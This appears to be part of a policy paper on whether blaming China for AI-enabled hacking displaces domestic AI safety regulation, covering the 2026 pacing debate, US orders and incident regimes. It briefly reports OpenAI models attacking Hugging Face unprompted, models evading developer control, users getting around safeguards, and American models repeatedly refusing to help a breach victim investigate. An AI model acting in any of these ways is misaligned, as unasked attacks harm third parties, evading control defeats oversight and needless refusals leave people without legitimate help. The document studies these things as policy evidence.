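The model rests on strong assumptions. Only one team can win, each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount, and a disaster is equally bad for both teams. No government can impose rules on them, and a team can't win customers by being safer. The teams also have equal enmity towards each other, capped at 1, because above that level a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Nobody has measured enmity or capability on these scales, so the results show the direction of the effects but not their size.

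Applying the model to China raises a further problem. When capabilities are known, the leader's safety depends on whichever team is in second place, and in 2026 that is probably another American company. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as winning the AI race, ahead of OpenAI. If that is right, Anthropic's nearest rival is in the same city, and neither accusing Beijing nor banning chip sales to China would change the leader's safety unless a Chinese laboratory were close enough to take second place or the American companies were acting together.

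### How the accused state reacts

In a security dilemma, one state takes a step to protect itself, and its rival responds in kind because it can't tell whether the step is defensive. Both can end up less secure even if neither wanted a conflict. AI models that find software flaws are especially likely to cause this problem, because a list of flaws is as useful for breaking into a system as for repairing it.

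In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article in the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. He warned that some countries could now find many flaws and carry out complex attacks cheaply, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China or discuss China's own hacking operations, which Beijing routinely denies.

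Anthropic presented its limited release of Mythos as a way to help defenders, but Chen saw the model as evidence of a growing American threat. Chinese officials who share his view have a reason to want a comparable Chinese model, and if they get one, American officials will probably see it as a threat.

There is little evidence that Chen's article was a reply to Anthropic, although it appeared days after Anthropic had described how Chinese-speaking hackers used Claude to hunt for unknown software flaws. Chen listed six kinds of risk, beginning with the danger to China's political system, and complained about foreign export controls. Mythos would have worried a minister of state security whether or not Anthropic had accused anyone.

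A day later, China's internet regulator released a new version of its AI governance framework, which identifies "loss of control" as a core risk. The framework is only guidance, but Martin notes that China already requires AI services to pass a government security review and register before they launch to the public. Chinese officials evidently think they can compete with the United States and still impose duties on their developers. Those reviews also help the government control what people read, so they are not purely safety regulation.

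Some Chinese engineers have reacted more angrily than Chen. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu that spread widely in mid-September. Liu expected AI to match him at his job within a year, but saw no point in holding back, because other companies would carry on and he would lose the work anyway. He felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies.

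That comparison would put enmity at 1 or higher in the model. Liu is one engineer, and DeepSeek did not endorse his post. But Zhang found that online comments overwhelmingly supported it and that prominent Chinese media covered it sympathetically. She reports that the Chinese technologists who know the American AI community best are starting to think that community is motivated only by hostility to China.

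Zhang links this anger to Amodei's broad criticism of the Chinese system and his wish for democracies to dominate AI. She gives much less weight to accusations of hacking. If she is right, Anthropic's general rhetoric about China has caused more hostility than its attribution of the Claude Code campaign.

### The pacing dispute of autumn 2026

The best recent test of the third premise is a dispute over whether to slow AI development. It began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) traces the events that followed and argues that they were as much about competition with China and deadlock in Washington as about safety.

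A few days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. The other was that in July OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei feared that a more capable group of agents with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

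Neither reason involved a foreign state. Amodei's plan was also mostly about developers. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Because he was concerned about China, Amodei wanted only a slowdown that would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it. Bauschard asked which abilities China would lead in, how long the lead would last, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination.

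Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed Amodei's call. According to *Trump Announces New 'AI Force', Maintains Pro-AI Stance Despite Warnings* (2026), the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon spoke that week at a Washington conference on the dangers of AI. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but did not think the industry should regulate itself, least of all led by a company preparing to go public.

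The White House resisted. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks said companies could slow down if they wanted to, without asking the government for anything in return, and that product liability should keep them in check. This view rests on a belief that courts do a better job than officials who approve products in advance, so someone could hold it even if there were no competition with China.

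Trump did bring up China. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was leading China and would continue to. *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (Ma, 2026) reported that on 19 September he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. He also announced an "AI Force", led by an AI "czar" and modelled on the Space Force he had created in his first term. *'Only High I.Q. individuals need apply!' Trump announces 'AI Force'* (Clarke, 2026) noted that he called fears about AI a hoax but said the government would also be "looking for BAD", using existing criminal and civil law.

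Ten days later, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

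In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would go much further. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit the use of AI to build better AI and the overall pace of development. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and that the government might be able to block training or releases. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture.

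Amodei still rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He supported keeping export controls while seeking cooperation with Beijing on safety, and praised the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. His plan would try to use the lead as Aschenbrenner had suggested, with the controls helping to make the slowdown possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted, without really arguing for it, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

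The proposed wait would hurt defenders less than supporters of racing might fear. It applies to using a new model to build its successor, so security teams could use the new model in the meantime. But the successor would arrive later, giving a Chinese developer two or three more months to catch up.

Attacks blamed on foreign states had little visible part in any of this. Amodei mentioned cyberattacks among the general risks of AI, but they were not one of his two reasons for slowing down. In the remarks that made the news, Trump spoke of beating China, and Sacks spoke of panic, liability and regulatory capture. Neither relied on the Claude Code campaign, although Trump could easily have cited it.

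Lee's article comes closest to the third premise. It links Trump's AI Force to the fear that a slowdown would help China, whose cheap models are increasingly popular with hackers. But Lee also gives a reason to doubt that repeated attribution creates urgency. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.4 million Chinese intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025. When Lee visited in July 2026, people mentioned the 2024 figure in almost every meeting but showed no real alarm, and the government was responding slowly. Taiwan's experience shows that officials can get used to such attacks, but not whether the attacks lead to racing, because Taiwan doesn't compete to build the most advanced models.

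The dispute partly fits the displacement argument. An incident with no foreign culprit led to an unusually strong demand for limits on developers, which is what we would expect if blaming a state usually diverts attention from developers. But the president rejected a slowdown even though China had nothing to do with the incident. General rivalry was enough to justify that position, and Sacks could defend much of it without mentioning China.

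Past accusations may still have mattered. American leaders have heard for years that China steals secrets and breaks into their networks, and this has probably made them less willing to let China get ahead. An effect that builds up slowly would be hard to see in the reaction to any one attack. The evidence from autumn 2026 does suggest that opponents of a slowdown didn't need a new accusation, because they already had the argument they wanted.

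### What the public prefers

Leaders who favour racing do not seem to be following public opinion. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing those rules. Eighty percent preferred keeping the rules, and nine percent preferred faster development. The result is more persuasive because the Special Competitive Studies Project promotes American leadership in technology and so has reason to worry about falling behind China.

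That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, asked Americans about AI that surpasses humans. Sixty-four percent thought nobody should build it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. The majority for stricter regulation in YouGov's British poll is less relevant here because that question was about testing and did not mention speed.

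Gallup asked people whether they would accept slower development, but did not tell them that a rival might pull ahead as a result. Someone who chose safety might answer differently if the question said that China would not slow down, or that Chinese hackers had just used AI to rob American companies. The polls therefore show that people prefer safety to speed when nobody mentions an enemy, but that preference may not hold once a foreign state has been blamed for an incident.

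## Whether safety regulation is crowded out

The fourth premise of the displacement argument is that governments respond to a hostile state instead of regulating AI developers, when they could have done both. This is true only if a safety rule would have passed, or stayed in force, had officials not been dealing with a foreign culprit. If a government sanctions China and passes no safety law, the law might have failed anyway because the industry lobbied against it or the party in power dislikes regulation.

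### How it could happen

Legislators have limited time, so a hearing spent on China leaves less time for developers' duties. At the House hearing in December 2025, Representative Magaziner got one short answer to his question about regulating safeguards before his time ran out. But an attack also draws more attention to AI. In a hypothetical case, a committee normally spends two hours a year on AI, half of it on developers' duties. After an attack it spends six hours, a quarter of it on developers' duties. The time spent on those duties rises from one hour to an hour and a half, even though their share has halved.

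Secrecy could also crowd out safety rules. If an agency classifies the evidence of a developer's mistakes, nobody outside can cite it in favour of a new rule.

Authority may also move to security agencies. They know more about hacking than any consumer regulator, but their job is to protect the country from adversaries, so they have little reason to ask whether a model gives dangerous medical advice. They may also want early access to a powerful model for their own operations more than they want to limit it.

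Finally, opponents of a rule can easily argue that it helps the enemy, even without an incident. Axios reported that Senator Chris Murphy had called the claim that regulation would mean losing the race to China a "fraud" before Anthropic disclosed the Claude Code campaign. An aide said that AI companies and investors had told Murphy on a trip to Silicon Valley that everything was worth it to beat China. Murphy concluded that they were really racing each other to market.

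### Three earlier incidents

Governments have responded to serious intrusions for much longer than they have regulated AI. Three American cases show what happened to domestic rules after officials named a culprit.

| Incident | Culprit named | Outward response | Domestic rules | Did the rules last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds (2020) | Russia | Sanctions and expulsions | Executive Order 14028, which led to security duties for companies selling software to the government | Partly: the order survives, but the government-wide duty ended in January 2026 |
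| Salt Typhoon (2024) | China | Sanctions on a Chinese company | A January 2025 ruling that telephone companies must secure their networks | No: the regulator withdrew it in November 2025 |
| Colonial Pipeline (2021) | A criminal gang | Seizure of part of the ransom | Security directives for pipeline operators | Yes, in a softer form: still binding in January 2026 |

In the SolarWinds case, hackers hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software and got into several government agencies. In April 2021 the Biden administration blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. A month later Biden signed Executive Order 14028. It directed officials to write guidance on secure software development and to make agencies buy only from suppliers that attested to following that guidance, according to a later order (Federal Register, 2025). Executive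 Order 14028 also created the Cyber Safety Review Board.

In January 2026 the White House budget office stopped requiring agencies to collect these attestations. It called them "unproven and burdensome" and accused the previous administration of putting compliance ahead of real security, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Agencies may still ask for attestations. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes this as one of the few areas of cybersecurity where the two administrations have diverged.

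The Salt Typhoon hacks, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group broke into at least eight American communications companies, are the best case for the fourth premise. On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law required telephone companies to protect their networks from unlawful interception. It said companies were unlikely to meet that duty without basic precautions, such as changing default passwords and requiring more than one proof of identity at login. It also proposed wider rules that would have required many communications companies to write security plans.

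On 20 November 2025 a new majority withdrew both. The majority argued in the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) that the 1994 law covers only live interception inside a company's switching premises, and that the commission could not enforce its earlier reading without first making rules. It also called the duty vague and preferred voluntary cooperation. While dropping the duties at home, the commission kept up its measures against China, which the same document lists. They include proceedings against testing laboratories with Chinese ties and an attempt to revoke a Hong Kong company's right to operate in the United States.

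The telephone industry's trade associations had used the attacker's identity in its defence, telling the FCC that Salt Typhoon had "unlimited resources against which private sector companies alone cannot defend themselves". Yet the commission acknowledged that the hackers had used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and companies don't need unlimited resources to patch known flaws.

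Commissioner Anna Gomez voted against the withdrawal and drew the opposite conclusion from the same threat. In her *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), she called the attack a wake-up call and argued that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop state-sponsored hackers. She wrote that if the ruling was unclear or rushed, the commission could have improved it through a normal rulemaking with public comment. She had proposed this, and her colleagues had declined. This is a strong reply to the legal objection, because the majority also withdrew the proposed rules that could have replaced the ruling.

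That still doesn't prove that blaming China caused the reversal. The vote followed party lines, according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC Rescinds Biden-Era Cyber Rule Meant to Address Salt Typhoon* (2025), and trade associations had been asking for the reversal since February. A commission that disliked regulation might have done the same if the hackers had been ordinary criminals. The commission also kept some binding duties, such as its recent requirement that operators of undersea cables write and carry out security plans.

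Some members of Congress still wanted to improve the telephone companies' defences, but through weaker measures. In September 2026, senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a bill under which government and industry would write voluntary best practices (Starks 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*).

After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) imposed mandatory cybersecurity rules on important pipelines. Operators protested, and the agency revised the rules to give them more flexibility, according to The Record's *TSA renews guidelines for pipelines*. The Department of Homeland Security reported that the TSA extended and strengthened them again in July 2024.

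The duties were still mandatory in January 2026. TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (2026) lists them: an operator must get its security plan approved, carry it out, test its incident response plan at least once a year, and keep records for inspectors. The agency expected about 100 operators to spend 80,231 hours a year on the paperwork, or roughly 800 hours each. The public cannot read what operators submit, so secrecy evidently doesn't rule out binding duties.

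The gang was criminal, but the TSA still cited "current threats to national security" to justify its directives. The case is therefore poor evidence that rules last longer when officials don't justify them on national security grounds.

### What three cases can show

After all three incidents, the government pursued the culprit and also imposed rules at home, so a security response does not always prevent domestic regulation. The table is consistent with the weaker claim that rules are less durable when the culprit is a foreign state, since the only rules to survive mostly intact followed an attack by criminals.

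Three cases are too few to support it, though. If exactly one of the three sets of rules was going to survive, for reasons unrelated to the culprit, there would be a one-in-three chance that the surviving set was the one imposed after the criminal attack.

There are also plausible unrelated reasons. The TSA has broad legal authority over transport security, while the FCC relied on a disputed reading of an old wiretapping law. The pipeline rules apply to about 100 operators, far fewer than the companies that sell software to the government. A new president took office in 2025 and dismantled many of his predecessor's policies. The causes also overlap. Biden signed Executive Order 14028 five days after the Colonial Pipeline shut down, so SolarWinds was probably not the only reason for it.

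All three cases led to new rules, so the table excludes incidents after which officials blamed a state and never proposed a rule. If crowding out usually happens that early, the table would miss it. A better test would list every major intrusion over several decades, including those with no known culprit, and compare how often binding rules followed.

Fear of a foreign state can also help domestic regulation. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, and adds that Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the law seem more urgent.

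But a law can pass and then have little effect. CISA, which has to write the detailed rule, missed its legal deadline. *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 28 September 2026) described companies as still waiting for the rule.

### AI policy after the espionage case

If blaming China for the Claude Code campaign crowded out safety regulation, one might expect officials to mention the campaign when they rejected or weakened a rule. None of four relevant documents from the following nine months mentions it.

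The first is President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order, which doesn't name China, describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and concludes that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win.

The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. It also told the FCC, which had scrapped the telephone companies' duties three weeks earlier, to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override state standards. Trump exempted state child safety laws from the legislation he planned to propose, but not state laws about catastrophic risks.

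This is the charge that rules help the enemy, made without mentioning any attack. Most of Trump's specific complaints were domestic. He said that fifty sets of rules would burden start-ups and that some states wanted to put "ideological bias" into models. According to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), a draft of the order leaked on 20 November, a week after Anthropic's disclosure. But Congress had been debating a ban on state AI laws since the spring, so the idea predated the disclosure.

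New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order. The act requires large developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks. Under the final agreement, developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

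The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, so the espionage case could not have inspired it. The sponsors could have cited the case when Hochul signed the bill, but in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they cited an international scientific report that warned of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

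The bill did get weaker, but because of ordinary lobbying, not the Chinese hacking group. Hochul had proposed replacing its text with the exact wording of a weaker California law, and legislators then bargained some stricter terms back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Axios reported that industry lobbyists had argued for uniform state laws.

The law was written with disasters in mind, and it might not have required Anthropic to report the Claude Code campaign, an ordinary theft of secrets that nevertheless alarmed Congress. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that set out the agreed changes, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. For a cyberattack to count, the model must also act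 with "no meaningful human oversight". The hackers in the Claude Code campaign made several important decisions for each target, and no public evidence suggests losses on that scale.

The third document is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It mentions "adversaries" and "external threats" but doesn't name any country or incident. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

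The order set up a review in several steps:

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
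4. The government and the developer choose which partners get early access, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Two of the proposed mechanisms of crowding out clearly operate here, since the tests are secret and an intelligence agency makes the most important decision. There are good reasons for both. Publishing the tests could help hackers or let developers train their models to get a particular score, and the NSA knows more about breaking into computers than the Commerce Department does. But outside researchers will find it hard to tell whether the NSA set the threshold sensibly or treated companies equally.

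It is less clear that the order displaced a stronger rule. Trump had promised to avoid burdensome regulation long before he signed it, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Without security concerns, there would probably have been no federal review. A voluntary review run by the NSA may therefore have added a little safety oversight. But the administration went much further ten days later, when it used export controls to stop Anthropic from serving foreigners.

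That episode helped produce the fourth document, a letter of 4 August 2026 in which five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, demanded that the administration set clear standards for restricting AI models. Gillibrand called the existing policy "a disaster" in her office's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). In the full letter, included in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), the senators ask for a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" set out in law.

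The senators cited two recent examples, the export order against Anthropic and the July breach by OpenAI's models, but not the Claude Code campaign. The breach had no foreign culprit and led them to ask for rules, which is consistent with the displacement argument. But they may have cited it because it was only a few weeks old, while the campaign was almost a year old.

China still featured prominently in the letter, this time as a reason for clear rules. The senators warned that if the government could cut off an American model without notice, customers would switch to Chinese ones. They reported that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the June order, and that the victim of the July breach had used a Chinese model to investigate it because American models kept refusing to help. So rivalry with China can be an argument for regulation as well as against it, but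 it affects what kind of regulation people ask for. The senators wanted predictable standards and a right of appeal, and they worried about disrupting access at least as much as about weak safeguards.

None of these four documents mentions the campaign, but that is only moderate evidence that it had little influence. A president can be influenced by an attack without mentioning it in an order, and classified briefings may have mattered more than a company's press release. Still, politicians usually like to cite vivid examples that support their case. Judging by these documents, the campaign seems to have neither helped safety regulation much nor visibly harmed it.

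### How security concerns could carry safety rules

Some safety duties may pass only because legislators are worried about security. Pipeline operators, for example, had only voluntary security reviews until an attack made compulsory ones politically possible. A legislator who thinks "AI safety" holds back the industry may still want companies to test whether their models can help hackers and to report serious misuse. Those duties would also help against some accidents. On this view, supporters of safety regulation should welcome a security argument and use it to get duties they could not get otherwise.

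Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, describes what such duties might look like in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). The paper proposes a compulsory system for dealing with incidents after a model's release. It draws on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where accidents can also kill thousands of people.

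Before releasing an advanced model to the public, a developer would write a **national security case**, a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat to national security. Its main claim would be broad, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Narrower claims would support it, such as that the model cannot help someone with technical skills but no security training to find and exploit software flaws. The developer would then support each narrower claim with evidence, for example by having security novices look for flaws with and without the model and showing that the model makes no difference.

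The case also determines what counts as an incident, because an incident is any event that weakens one of its claims. Suppose a developer has claimed that its model can't help a non-expert intercept communications at an electricity substation, and then finds a user getting that help. The developer has to report it even if the power supply is not disrupted. Nuclear operators already report near misses. In 2024 one told its regulator that a backup containment structure had been out of operation for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

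The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. If harm was spreading, the agency would coordinate the response, for example by getting power companies and other agencies to restore the electricity grid.

After the emergency, the agency could investigate the cause. It could demand documents and extensive access to the model, including some access to its internal workings. It could then order every relevant developer, not just the one that reported the incident, to make improvements. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) gives the example of a user who gets around a model's safeguards while trying to make a biological weapon. The agency would find out how the user got around the safeguards, and might require developers to improve the classifiers that detect such attempts.

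Under these rules, if Anthropic had claimed that Claude Code could not substantially help with intrusions, the hackers' success in the Claude Code campaign would have weakened that claim, and Anthropic would have had a day to tell the agency. The agency could then have examined the safeguards and required other companies to fix the same weakness. An intrusion by a criminal gang or a student could trigger the same investigation, so attributing the campaign to China could not have diverted it.

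Ortega acknowledges several gaps. Developers would have an incentive to claim as little as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer incidents to report. He suggests that the agency could review each case in advance and require certain broad claims. He leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim and whether the system would apply to open-weight models, which many hackers now prefer. The system also covers only publicly available models, so lawmakers would have to extend it to cover incidents like OpenAI's July 2026 breach, which happened during internal testing.

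Security concerns may not be enough to get such a law passed. At the FCC, the majority and Gomez agreed that China was a serious threat but disagreed completely about what companies should have to do. A commissioner who supported the withdrawal even began an FCC statement with the words "Cybersecurity is national security." Agreement about the threat may get a rule onto the agenda, but opponents can still argue that voluntary cooperation protects the country better. Export controls and binding duties can appear in the same proposal, as they do in Dario Amodei's November 2026 plan, but that plan is not law either.

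### When safety comes to mean security

Even if security concerns produce rules, those rules may cover only part of what people used to mean by safety. An official who thinks mainly about enemies will ask whether a foreign spy or terrorist could misuse a model, but may not ask whether the model gives patients bad advice, discriminates against job applicants or acts against its developer's wishes.

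Two governments dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. In February, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its remit included assessing foreign AI systems.

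Both changes came before the Claude Code campaign, so the campaign did not cause them. An organisation's name is also weak evidence of what it does. The British institute has continued to fund research on keeping advanced AI under human control, which is a safety problem even when no enemy is involved. But ministers explicitly removed bias from the institute's priorities.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and some AI safety groups have used talk of an arms race with China to justify lower safety standards than engineers apply to other dangerous technologies. Their main subject is military AI, and they work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies.

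Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the early history of nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the first atomic bombs, argued that experts should estimate a technology's risks and society should decide how much risk to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Anyone could dispute that number, and the United States set its safety standards through public deliberation even during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers now both estimate the risk and decide how much is acceptable, and borrow respectable engineering terms such as "safety case" for much looser methods.

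The same objection would apply to Ortega's national security case if the developer chose the claims and ran the tests, but it would be weaker if a government agency reviewed them. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably want more than a government review, including an agreed limit on risk and evidence that a system works for its specific purpose.

Their argument differs somewhat from the complaint that a focus on security leaves out misaligned behaviour, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. They see speculation about "existential" risks as part of the problem, because it lets technologists present themselves as the people who should decide. A researcher worried about AI escaping human control might share their view of the arms race but disagree with them about almost everything else.

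They are more persuasive about whose harm gets counted. Starr distinguished the risk that one event will kill many people from the risk to each individual, and thought military organisations gave too much weight to the first. Rules written for national security may also give it too much weight. Ortega deliberately limits his system to the most extreme threats, and contrasts it with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of AI hazards, which also covers human rights violations. New York's threshold of fifty people in a single incident has a similar effect, because an AI system that seriously injured one person in each of a thousand separate incidents would never reach it.

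Security language can still cover misalignment. Ortega lists loss of control among the threats a developer should address, New York includes a model that evades its developer's control, and the five senators mentioned "misalignment in the models themselves" alongside misuse by adversaries and criminals.

The narrowing is much clearer in Executive Order 14409. Its tests measure only a model's hacking ability, so a model that deceived its developer but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify for review. Its enforcement section targets people who use AI to break into computers. Neither part fits OpenAI's July breach, which happened before any release that the voluntary review could have covered and involved no hostile user for prosecutors to charge.
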